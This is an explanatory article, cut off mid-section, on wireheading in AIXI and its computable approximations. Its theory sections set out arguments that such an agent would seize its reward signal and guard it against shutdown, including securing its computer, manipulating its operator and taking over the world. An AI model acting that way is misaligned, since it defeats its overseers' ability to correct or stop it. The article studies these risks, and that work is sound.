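# Wireheading in computable approximations of AIXI

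## AIXI, its approximations and the meaning of wireheading

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns about an unknown world and acts in it to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as an account of ideal behaviour with unlimited computing power. No computer can run AIXI, but a few programs that approximate it have run in very small simulated worlds. Wireheading is a failure in which a reward-seeking agent takes control of its reward signal, or of the machinery behind that signal, and no longer needs to do the task. Theorists expect AIXI to wirehead, but few experiments have tested whether its approximations do.

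*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) introduced the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Aslanides's master's thesis, *AIXIJS* (2016), followed with a program that runs in a web browser and places an AIXI approximation and several related theoretical agents in small mazes. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter wrote up that work in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), where they counted only these two sets of non-trivial experiments on AIXI.

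### The loop of action, observation and reward

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step t, the agent sends an action to its environment. The environment then changes its internal state, which the agent generally cannot see, and sends back a percept consisting of an observation (such as a camera image or a few bits) and a reward. The record of actions and percepts so far is the agent's history, which is the only information the agent has about the environment.

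Mathematically, an environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the latest action. The theory of AIXI drops two assumptions made in much of reinforcement learning: that the current observation contains everything relevant, and that no mistake is permanent.

In this set-up, the reward is a number that the agent receives through the same channel as the observation. The agent's objective refers only to that number, not to how well the agent is really doing. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. A physical process produces the observed reward, typically code that computes it from sensor data. The observed reward tracks the intended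 one only as long as this process works as the designer assumed.

The set-up is also what Aslanides calls "implicitly dualistic", because the agent's computation takes place outside the environment. The agent affects the environment only through its actions, the environment affects the agent only through percepts, and no event in the environment can rewrite the agent's program or interrupt its reasoning. Real machines are different, since a robot's processor is part of its environment. A dualistic agent cannot wirehead by editing its own code, but its actions can still affect whatever produces the reward, which is part of the environment, so the question of wireheading still arises.

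### AIXI's action rule

Veness and colleagues write the action that AIXI picks at time t as

$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program; q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each program is a candidate environment that takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum includes all programs that output exactly the percepts the agent has received so far, followed by one particular imagined future. A program that gets even one past percept wrong is permanently excluded. Each remaining program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)),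 so a 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace this weighting to Epicurus, who held that one should keep every theory that fits the observations, and to William of Occam, who advised keeping only the simplest. Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, published in 1964, reconciles the two by keeping every consistent theory and giving shorter ones more weight. AIXI adds decision making to Solomonoff's theory. The programs in the formula are deterministic, but the rule also covers worlds that involve chance. It has a formally equivalent version that mixes probabilistic environments, each weighted by 2 to the minus K, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it.

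The expression in square brackets is the sum of the rewards along an imagined future. The alternating maxima and sums to its left make up the expectimax calculation, which chooses the agent's action at each maximum and averages over the possible percepts at each sum. The calculation starts at the last step, where it finds the action with the highest average reward for every possible history up to that point. It then uses the values of those actions to choose the best actions one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the present choice.

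Suppose an agent can pull a lever that always gives a reward of 6 or open one of two doors. One door always gives 10 and the other gives nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. With one step left, the lever is better, because opening a door gives only 5 on average. With two steps left, opening a door is better. It gives 5 on average and shows the agent which door gives 10 on the next step, for an expected total of 15 against the lever's 12. The formula contains no separate instruction to explore. The agent gathers information when it expects that doing so will increase its total reward over the steps it plans for.

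How far ahead the agent looks depends on the horizon, m. In the rule above, a reward m steps away counts in full and a reward one step later does not count at all. Aslanides uses a smoother version, which multiplies each future reward by a factor that shrinks with distance and lets the horizon go to infinity. Under the usual geometric discount, with a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and 95% of the total weight falls within the next 29 steps. But a program cannot carry out an infinite calculation, so in practice the horizon must be finite. A reward beyond it has no influence on the plan, however large it is.

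### What an approximation has to replace

AIXI is uncomputable because of its sum over programs. Deciding which programs to include requires knowing whether each one will ever print the required percepts, and no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish or run for ever. Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer computation gets closer to the right answer but no finite amount reaches it. They recommend treating AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour, as decision theorists treat the minimax principle, and not as an algorithm.

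Any approximation of AIXI has to replace both the mixture, which does the learning, and the search, which does the planning. The mixture is an uncomputable sum, and the computation needed for an exact expectimax search grows exponentially with the horizon m, as the number of possible action-percept pairs raised to the power m.

To approximate the mixture, the programmer picks a model class, a set of possible environments small or regular enough to compute with. Veness and colleagues use context tree weighting, an efficient method of predicting the next bit from recent ones, while Aslanides mostly uses short lists of candidate mazes. Both search with ρUCT, which estimates the expectimax value from a sample of simulated futures.

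The Bayesian agent that results has a name of its own, AIξ. The letter ξ (xi) stands for the mixture, the agent's overall prediction:

$$\xi(e)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

Here e is a percept, M is the model class, ν (nu) is an environment in M, and w is the agent's current degree of belief that ν is the real environment. After each percept the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, multiplying each environment's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), where ξ is the mixture. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, its tile gives a reward on three steps in four, and under the second, the tile never does. The agent waits one step and gets no reward. That outcome had probability 0.25 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so the weights move from 0.5 each to 0.2 and 0.8. AIξ then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the mixture.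 AIXI is AIξ with every computable environment in the model class and the simplicity weights as its starting beliefs.

AIμ is the same maximiser, but it is given the true environment, μ (mu), so it only has to plan. Nobody proposes it as a realistic agent, since a real agent would have to learn the environment, but it is a useful benchmark. If AIμ misses reward in a maze, its search must be at fault, whereas AIξ can also fail because its model of the environment is wrong.

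How much predictive accuracy the agent loses by using a smaller model class depends on which models the programmer includes. Veness and colleagues adapt a proof of Hutter's which shows that if the true environment is in the class with starting weight w, the agent's total expected squared prediction error over its whole life is at most −ln w. With a hundred equally weighted models, that is a small total of about 4.6. The guarantee weakens as the best model in the class gets worse. It also covers only the percepts that follow actions the agent takes. A Bayesian agent, including AIXI, can conclude that its present course is good enough, stop exploring, and stay wrong indefinitely about places it never visits. An approximate agent may therefore leave its reward signal alone only because no model in its class includes a way to tamper with it, or because it never explored that possibility.

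### What counts as wireheading

The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that they had put wires into rats' brains and given the animals levers that sent a current through the wires. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a rat would go to great lengths to press the lever or to avoid it, depending on where the wire ended. In later experiments, rats that could choose between food and stimulation of the brain's reward centres chose the stimulation to the point of starvation. Hibbard writes that mammal brains do not fit the formal model of an agent, but they do generate reward signals that define their motives.

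The standard illustration of wireheading in an artificial agent is the chess program in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016). The program receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can modify its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. Everitt and Hutter model this with an inner reward, which a judge issues after looking at the true state of the board, and a function that turns the inner reward into the observed one. Without interference, the function returns the inner reward unchanged, but after the agent has altered its sensors, the function returns 1 whatever the judge decides.

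Exploiting a badly written reward function differs from wireheading, although the two can look similar from outside. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give the example of a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. On their account, the reward function in such a case measures what it was built to measure, but the measurement is a poor stand-in for what the designer wanted. The designer can fix this by specifying the task better. A better specification doesn't help against wireheading if the agent can overwrite the result, so the designer has to keep the reward signal out of the agent's control.

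The gripper is a less clear example than it seems. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that reaches it, and a gripper that blocks the camera's view could well count as the second, depending on whether one thinks the designer was entitled to assume a clear view. Definitions of wireheading also vary. Africa and Ting treat it as a special case of "reward hacking", which means gaining reward in unintended ways, while Everitt and colleagues apply the word only to interference with the reward function's code or output.

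The wide sense of wireheading is the practical one for AIXI and its approximations. In this sense, an agent wireheads when it gains reward by taking control of the reward signal, or of the sensors and functions that produce it, instead of doing the intended task. A dualistic agent treats the sensor, the code and the wire as parts of the environment that affect one incoming number, the reward. Its equations do not include the intended task, so an observer must know what the designer wanted to judge whether the agent has wireheaded.

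### Why the tests take place in gridworlds

A gridworld is a simulated board of square tiles on which the agent can move from one tile to a neighbouring one. Some tiles are walls, some are empty, and some pay a reward. In Aslanides and colleagues' version, the agent has five actions (four directions and standing still), sees only which of the four adjacent tiles are walls, and receives one of three possible rewards. That makes 16 × 3 = 48 conceivable percepts and 240 action-percept pairs per step, so a naive expectimax only six steps deep would have to examine about 190 trillion sequences. Sampling avoids most of this work, but the agent still has to plan afresh before every move. It reasons about whole histories, which never recur, so it cannot store the value of a situation and look it up later. Learning the layout of a board also quickly becomes impractical. If the agent knew only that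 each tile of a 6 × 6 board was either empty or a wall, there would be about 70 billion possible boards, and Aslanides estimated that a complete list of them would not fit in a laptop's memory. His standard test world measures 10 × 10, and the agent is given the layout in advance.

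## What theory predicts an ideal AIXI would do with access to its reward

Several authors have argued that AIXI would wirehead. Taken together, their arguments yield five predictions:

1. The agent takes control of its reward signal once it knows how.
2. It works out from indirect evidence that control is possible.
3. It gives up nearer, legitimate reward to get control.
4. It loses interest in the intended task afterwards.
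5. It protects the reward channel against interruption.

A program could match some of these predictions and not others. For example, it might flip a switch that its designer described to it but be unable to infer on its own that such a switch exists.

The idea that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel came before the formal work. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), on the forum LessWrong, credits an early version to the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that this control would prevent AIXI's users from training it through that channel.

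### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split the world into an inner environment, where the task is, and a "delusion box", which every observation passes through before reaching the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace the box's program with any other, including one that outputs the maximum reward whatever happens in the inner environment.

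The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to give the box's existence as high a probability as their argument needs. Call that probability P, let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, because it pays 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore switches to the box no later than when

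$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent would average a reward of 0.75 without using the box, the threshold is 0.8. Both bounds are biased against using the box. They assume that an agent gets nothing if it tries the box when there isn't one, and gets the full reward of 1 on every step if it declines in that same world. The actual difference would usually be smaller, so the agent would normally switch below this threshold.

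Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves call them "statements" and "arguments". Hibbard also observes that they apply to any agent of this form, not just AIXI, however it calculates its probabilities. The same argument therefore covers an approximation with a small model class if one of its models contains the box and gains enough weight.

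Ring and Orseau put three other agents in front of the box, each with a different measure of success:

- A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the score. It programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. If the honest route takes ten steps and the shortest sequence takes four, the box is the better choice once its probability exceeds 1 in 64.
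- A prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes the box output something predictable as soon as it believes the box exists.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can. The output of its own program teaches it nothing about the inner environment, so the optimal version does not use the box consistently.

Everitt and Hutter reach the same conclusion about reward maximisers more directly. They define an action's value as the observed reward the agent expects from it, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each after that action. In their chess example, the board position matters only through its effect on the observed reward. If the agent is nearly certain that some action leaves its sensor stuck at 1, that action is worth nearly 1, and no legitimate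 move can be worth more.

They also programmed a toy version with 20 states, combining five states of the world with four sensor settings: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The reward maximiser could go straight to any state, and it always chose one with the sensor stuck at 3. This is weak evidence about learning agents, because the agent already knew what each sensor setting did and made only one move. The result mainly confirms that the program implements the definition correctly.

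### When control is worth a detour

Aslanides writes that the reward from a seized signal "clearly dominates" what the agent could get by following the rules. In any single step, the seized reward is at least as high, because the agent can set it to the maximum, which no reward earned by following the rules can exceed. But the agent may need time to gain control of the signal, and if it discounts future rewards, that delay makes seizing the signal less valuable.

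Suppose an agent with a geometric discount factor γ (gamma) needs d steps to reach control, earns nothing on the way, and afterwards receives the maximum reward, r_max, for ever. Control wins when its discounted value exceeds the value of the honest policy:

$$\gamma^{d}\,\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}>V_{\text{honest}}$$

If the honest source gives an average reward of r̄ per step, its value is r̄/(1 − γ). The common factor 1/(1 − γ) cancels, which leaves γ^d · r_max > r̄.

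Suppose rewards are capped at 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent receives an average of 0.75 per step if it does its task as intended. The total discounted reward is then 75 for doing the task and 100 for taking control of the reward immediately. If taking control requires 28 steps without reward, the total is about 75.5, but with 29 steps it falls to 74.7. The agent should therefore accept up to 28 steps without reward to gain control.

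The table shows the longest period without reward that AIXI would accept to gain control of its reward, with rewards capped at 1. This limit depends strongly on the discount and on how much reward AIXI could get by doing the intended task.

| Average honest reward | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 steps | 68 steps | 692 steps |
| 0.75 | 2 steps | 28 steps | 287 steps |
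| 0.95 | 0 steps | 5 steps | 51 steps |

If an agent can keep earning its usual reward on the way to controlling its reward signal, it gives up nothing, so taking control is better however far away it is. Control adds nothing if the honest source already gives the maximum reward on every step. The prediction that AIXI gives up nearer reward is therefore conditional, and an experiment tests it only if the detour yields more total reward within the program's finite search horizon.

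The calculations so far assume the agent is sure that taking control of its reward will work. Suppose instead that it can test a switch that might give it control, and that the test takes one step and loses only that step's reward if it fails. With the same discount of 0.99 and honest average of 0.75, success would raise the agent's total from 75 to 100, while failure would lower it to 74.25. The test is therefore worth making if the chance of success is above about 3%. If failure meant no reward ever again, the chance would need to be above 75%. So whether an ideal agent experiments with its reward signal depends heavily on what happens if an experiment fails.

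### Inferring that control is possible

AIXI begins with no knowledge of sensors, wires or keyboards. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that it would learn about them anyway. Suppose the agent's reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. AIXI's model class contains every computable hypothesis, so it includes the hypothesis that reward works this way, provided that a computer could in principle simulate the world. Since that hypothesis is true, it will "likely come to dominate" the agent's beliefs. If some course of action would then let the agent take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI would find and follow it.

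As long as the person presses the keys fairly, the hypothesis that reward follows the key press and the hypothesis that reward follows good work predict the same percepts. The agent cannot tell them apart from experience, so their relative weight depends on their length in bits.

Cohen returned to this problem with Hutter and Michael Osborne in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). He explained their argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the number, software reads the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Two models explain everything the agent has seen. In the "distal" model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the "proximal" model,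 it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is correct by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
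2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments that separate the two models are cheap.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win. Here the weaker players are the people who want to stop it.

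AIXI satisfies the first two more or less by definition, since it considers every computable hypothesis and its expectimax calculation accounts for what it would learn from each action. Unlimited planning also makes the sixth plausible, to the extent that the agent's model of its opponents is right. The other three depend on the agent's environment, and the one about bias also depends on how briefly AIXI's programming language can express each model.

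Cohen told Hear This Idea that he would expect the third assumption to fail for a chess program that can only move pieces. The rule "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a model of the Earth with a computer on it that evaluates chess games, and it is hard to see which moves would test between the two. Everitt and Hutter's chess player wireheads because they suppose that it can modify its sensors. The two accounts are compatible, but the prediction depends on what the agent's actions can affect.

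Ring and Orseau also assume that their agent has explored until it is confident that the delusion box exists. But AIXI, like other Bayesian agents, can stop exploring too soon, so it might settle into a routine before it runs the experiment that would reveal the box.

### Indifference to the task and protection of the channel

Once the reward is at its maximum, AIXI's formula treats every action that keeps it there as equally good. The agent becomes indifferent to the task but has no motive to abandon it. In the delusion-box model, it still sends an action to the inner environment on every step. That action could be useful work, but only a tie-breaking rule would ensure that it was. If keeping control of the reward requires the agent to be elsewhere or do something else, it stops working on the task.

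Ring and Orseau conclude that the reward-maximising, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have no inherent interest in their environment, "but only in some inner value". They compare the reward maximiser's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information. It needs to overwrite only the reward part of its observation, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace their observations and so blind themselves.

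An agent that can still observe its environment can also watch for threats. To study this, Ring and Orseau place the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They define a survival agent, which scores 1 on each step if its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the reward maximiser's program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The optimal reward maximiser then gets 1 exactly when its program is intact, just as the survival agent does, so the two behave identically. Ring and Orseau think the result has a more general meaning, but they argue it only for this case. The result also requires an agent that can represent damage to its own computation, and it is doubtful that AIXI, which is dualistic, can do this.

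If a cut in the reward channel would register as a reward of zero, AIXI has a reason to stop anyone from cutting it, even if it has no concept of its own program. Maximising expected reward also sets no threshold below which a risk is small enough to ignore. Cohen says that an agent already almost certain of maximal reward for the next million years would still act to reduce the small remaining risk, for example by building a defence against comets.

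The podcast's host suggested that an agent might overwrite a memory cell in its own computer and leave the world alone. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so a plan that maximised long-term reward would also have to secure the computer.

### Objections and replies

AIXI's goal is to maximise the reward number that arrives in its percept, so seizing the signal fulfils that goal without changing it. Wireheading is therefore consistent with Stephen Omohundro's argument, cited by Hibbard, that AI agents will try to protect their utility functions, the measures of success that they maximise, from corruption. Everitt and Hutter compare wireheading with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers pleasant delusions to anyone who enters it. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, but an agent with preferences about the state of the world would not. Yampolskiy surveyed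 the literature in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity, although many people thought otherwise.

Hibbard proposes giving the agent a different goal. His agent first learns a model of its environment, then calculates utility from the state of that model. He compares this to how he cares about his dogs, whose happiness he judges from what he believes about them even when he can't see them. A false observation does not make the dogs happier, so such an agent has no reason to produce one. Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof. The designer must also know enough about the environment to specify in advance which parts of the model matter.

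An agent may still wirehead even if it treats reward only as evidence of what its designer values. Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess player that gives a probability of 2/3 to the true scoring rule, under which a loss counts as −1, and 1/3 to a false rule, under which a loss counts as 1. A neutral result counts as 0 under both. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. Only the false rule would explain that reading, so the agent expects to become certain that losing was right, and it prefers this to the neutral result. Their remedy forbids any action after which the predicted sensor readings would differ from what the agent's current beliefs about the scoring rule imply. They prove that this removes the incentive to tamper with the sensor, but only for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and only if its predictions of sensor readings match its beliefs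 about the scoring rule whenever the sensor is working properly.

These proposals change the agent, so they don't affect the predictions about AIXI itself. Shortening the planning horizon is a smaller change, and it does weaken some of those predictions. Cohen told the Hear This Idea podcast that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not take over the world for its reward, because experiments would use up too much of the time it cares about. Cohen and colleagues designed a variant of AIXI that maximises reward only within the current episode and works in a sealed room with a human operator. The episode ends when the operator leaves, before the agent's actions can have any effect outside. Given one formal assumption, they prove that the agent eventually learns that interfering with the outside world cannot raise its reward. Cohen concedes that it might still manipulate the operator inside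 the room. A short horizon rules out lengthy plans to control the reward, but quick ones can still be worthwhile to the agent.

A different objection comes from Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target", which the host cited. The post argues that training, which produces most reinforcement learners, selects agents that happened to earn reward, much as a breeder selects dogs, and that these agents need not pursue reward themselves. Human evolution is the usual example, since natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and depends only on real events, while a training program can also use imagined situations. He added that an agent which must discover its goal in each new task has to treat some observation as evidence of that goal, and that it can interfere with the observation. The dispute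 matters for trained neural networks but has little bearing on AIXI, or on approximations that plan with the same formula, because that formula explicitly adds up predicted rewards.

A designer might also try to teach the agent that tampering does not count, by holding false numbers in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen answers that the proximal model still fits the training data if it includes an exception, so that reward is what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. Each exception makes the model more complex, however, and he would like to see research on whether this could bias the agent strongly enough against the model. This is a serious possibility for AIXI, which penalises every extra bit.

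### How much computation each prediction needs

Ring and Orseau do not assume that their agents are computable, because only incomputable agents can be sure of finding the optimal strategy. Most of the predictions require much less computation. To take control of a known switch, a program needs a model in which the switch works and a search that finds how to reach it. The agent in Everitt and Hutter's toy model had only 20 states to compare. To give up nearer reward for the switch, a program also needs a horizon long enough for the gain to outweigh the loss. Once it controls the switch, its indifference to the task follows from the cap on rewards and takes no extra computation.

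The prediction that the agent will discover for itself that it can control its reward relies most on the part of AIXI that no computer can run, its set of all computable hypotheses. That set includes the hypothesis about the key from the start. A programmer who instead writes a short list of possible worlds has to include one with a controllable reward signal, and has then done most of the inference for the agent. Cohen's first assumption requires only hypotheses as good as a human's, so unlimited computation is not strictly necessary, but the model class would have to be far richer than a list of mazes.

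The amount of computation an agent needs to protect its reward depends on the threat. If a known event switches off the reward in a small environment, a planner with modest computation could learn to prevent it. People who adapt to what the agent does are much harder to guard against, because the agent has to predict their responses and plan around them. Even unlimited computation helps only if the environment allows the agent some way to protect its reward.

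## MC-AIXI-CTW: a general learner that was never offered its reward signal

MC-AIXI-CTW, a program by Veness and colleagues, starts with no list of possible worlds and no description of its surroundings. It learns to predict its percepts from patterns in earlier ones. This makes it more interesting to test for wireheading than an agent whose designer has already described the switch. Nobody seems to have run such a test, but the algorithm is simple enough to work out much of what would happen.

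### Learning from a string of bits

The agent records its actions, observations and rewards as a string of bits. In one of the simplest test worlds, a 4 × 4 grid with a reward in one corner, an action takes two bits, an observation one and a reward one, so ten steps add 40 bits to the history. In Veness and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, each step takes 26 bits, eight of them for the reward. The reward bits form an ordinary binary number, which cannot be negative, so in tasks with penalties the program adds a constant to every reward. The reported results leave out this constant.

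The program learns to predict each bit of the next percept from the bits before it. The history includes the agent's actions, but the program never predicts them, because the agent chooses them. The planner can therefore add a possible action to the history and get a prediction of what would follow.

The basic predictor is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, which treats the bits as tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. After a zeros and b ones, it gives the probability that the next bit is 1 as

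$$\Pr(1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

With no data, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 1/2. A single 1 raises it to 3/4, while three zeros and a one give 3/10. It never reaches 0 or 1, so every percept has a nonzero probability.

A single running count cannot model how the reward depends on what has just happened. A prediction suffix tree can, because it keeps separate counts for different recent contexts. A small tree might have three contexts: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 1 and then 0, or the last two bits were both 0. Larger trees distinguish more contexts and use bits from further back.

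CTW does not pick one of these trees. It averages the predictions of every tree up to a maximum depth D. There are 26 such trees for D = 3 and 458,330 for D = 5, and five of the nine tests used D = 96. No computer could go through them one by one, but a recursion gives the exact average:

$$P_n=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n+\tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here n is a context, and KTₙ is the probability that the KT estimator assigns to all the bits that have followed that context so far. The contexts n0 and n1 each extend n one bit further back. The formula gives equal weight to the possibility that this extra bit is irrelevant and the possibility that it matters. The recursion stops at depth D, where Pₙ equals KTₙ. A new bit affects only the contexts that match the latest history, so each update involves D + 1 nodes, or 97 at depth 96.

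The repeated halving also favours simple trees. With D = 3, the tree that ignores context has a starting weight of 1/2, and the three-context tree above has 1/32. This penalty on large trees is similar to AIXI's penalty on long programs.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) described the first version of the agent, which used one tree for all the bits. The later version gives each percept bit its own tree, so reward bits and observation bits do not share counts. It performed at least as well.

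Veness and colleagues prove that the predictions converge quickly, with the average squared error after n steps shrinking roughly as (log n)/n, if the world follows fixed rules, each percept depends on a limited number of recent steps, and the trees are deep enough. A depth of 96 bits covers 24 steps in the 4 × 4 grid but fewer than four in Pac-Man. They warn that the agent will do badly where no tree of limited depth predicts well, and that it could not realistically handle real-world images or sound.

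### Planning by simulated futures

To choose an action, ρUCT builds a search tree of possible futures that starts from the present history. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent acts, and chance nodes, where it receives a percept. They correspond to the maxima and sums of expectimax. Each simulated future goes through four stages:

1. **Selection.** The planner moves down the existing tree, choosing actions by the formula below and drawing percepts at random from CTW's predictions.
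2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a future that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node.
3. **Playout.** It continues with random actions, still drawing percepts from CTW, until the future is m steps long.
4. **Backup.** It adds up the rewards and uses the totals to update the average stored at each node it passed.

At a decision node with history h, the planner first tries every action once. After that it picks the action a with the highest value of

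$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

In the first term, V̂(ha) is the average total reward that followed the action in earlier simulations, m is the number of steps remaining, and α and β are the smallest and largest possible rewards. The second term is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried. T(h) is the number of visits to the node, T(ha) is the number of those visits in which the planner chose the action, and C sets the size of the bonus.

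Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, ten steps remain and C is 1. The planner has tried going left 90 times, with an average total reward of 4, and going right 10 times, with an average of 3. Left scores about 0.63 and right about 0.98, so the next simulation goes right.

Dividing by the reward range puts the averages on a common scale, but it also means that widening the range to fit a tampered signal would shrink the differences between ordinary rewards. If the programmer raised the largest reward to 100 for this purpose, the first terms in this example would shrink to 0.004 and 0.003. The search would then split its simulations almost evenly between left and right unless it happened to sample a very large reward. This follows from the formula, but Veness and colleagues did not measure it.

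During a simulation, CTW updates its counts with the imagined percepts as if they were real, and the program reverses those updates afterwards. Later steps of a simulation can therefore use what the agent would have learned from earlier ones. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the expectimax values for the model. The planner can stop at any point and return the action with the highest average so far.

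In theory this makes the agent explore whenever exploring is worthwhile, but the horizon is too short to include the benefits of most discoveries. Veness and colleagues therefore also make the agent act at random some of the time. On the 4 × 4 grid, the chance of a random action starts at 90% and falls by 0.01% of its current value at each step, so more than 8,000 of the first 25,000 actions are random.

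### Nine tests, none with access to the reward

Most of the nine test worlds are standard problems. In two of them, a row of four cells and the 4 × 4 grid, every observation is identical, so the agent must work out its position from its own recent moves. In the Cheese Maze, a mouse sees only the adjacent walls, loses 1 point for each move and 10 for hitting a wall, and gains 10 for finding the cheese. Three worlds are games: noughts and crosses against a random player, a three-card form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it.

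The Tiger problem tests whether the agent will accept a small penalty to get information. One of two doors hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which gives a reward of −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safer has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Two reports that agree raise the probability of being right to about 97% and the expected reward of opening the door to about 6.7. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up to open a door.

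Veness and colleagues let each agent learn with random exploration, then turned exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where they were compared. With enough experience and simulation, it came close to the best possible score on the eight smaller problems. This took from 2,500 steps of experience in the Cheese Maze to five million in poker. The slowest problem, Extended Tiger, needed 25,000 simulations and 12.6 seconds per action on a workstation of the time.

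They also replaced the search tree with a simpler planner, which averages random playouts after each possible first action. On most of the problems the scores barely changed. The exception was Extended Tiger, where the full search averaged 3.97 per step and the simpler planner −0.97. Extended Tiger requires several steps in the right order, as does a detour to a distant switch, so it is the only one of the eight problems that gives much evidence about whether the agent could manage such a detour.

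Pac-Man was the hardest test, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent moves through a 17 × 17 maze without a map. It sees the adjacent walls, any food or ghosts in a direct line, and a rough signal of how close the nearest food is. It gains 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 if a ghost catches it. The agent looked only four steps ahead, but it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It improved steadily with more experience and simulations, although it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Veness and colleagues note that it had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but the rewards they list include nothing for catching one.

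None of the nine worlds had an action that altered the reward channel. In each, a fixed rule turned the state of the maze or game into a reward, so the agent could raise its reward only by doing better at the task. A non-exhaustive search of preprints found no later wireheading test of MC-AIXI-CTW. The closest experiment is Aslanides's gridworld with a self-modification tile, but the agent there works from a hand-built set of possible worlds.

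### What the agent would predict about an unvisited tile

The formulas show roughly what MC-AIXI-CTW would do with such a tile. The figures here are inferences from the algorithm, not experimental results.

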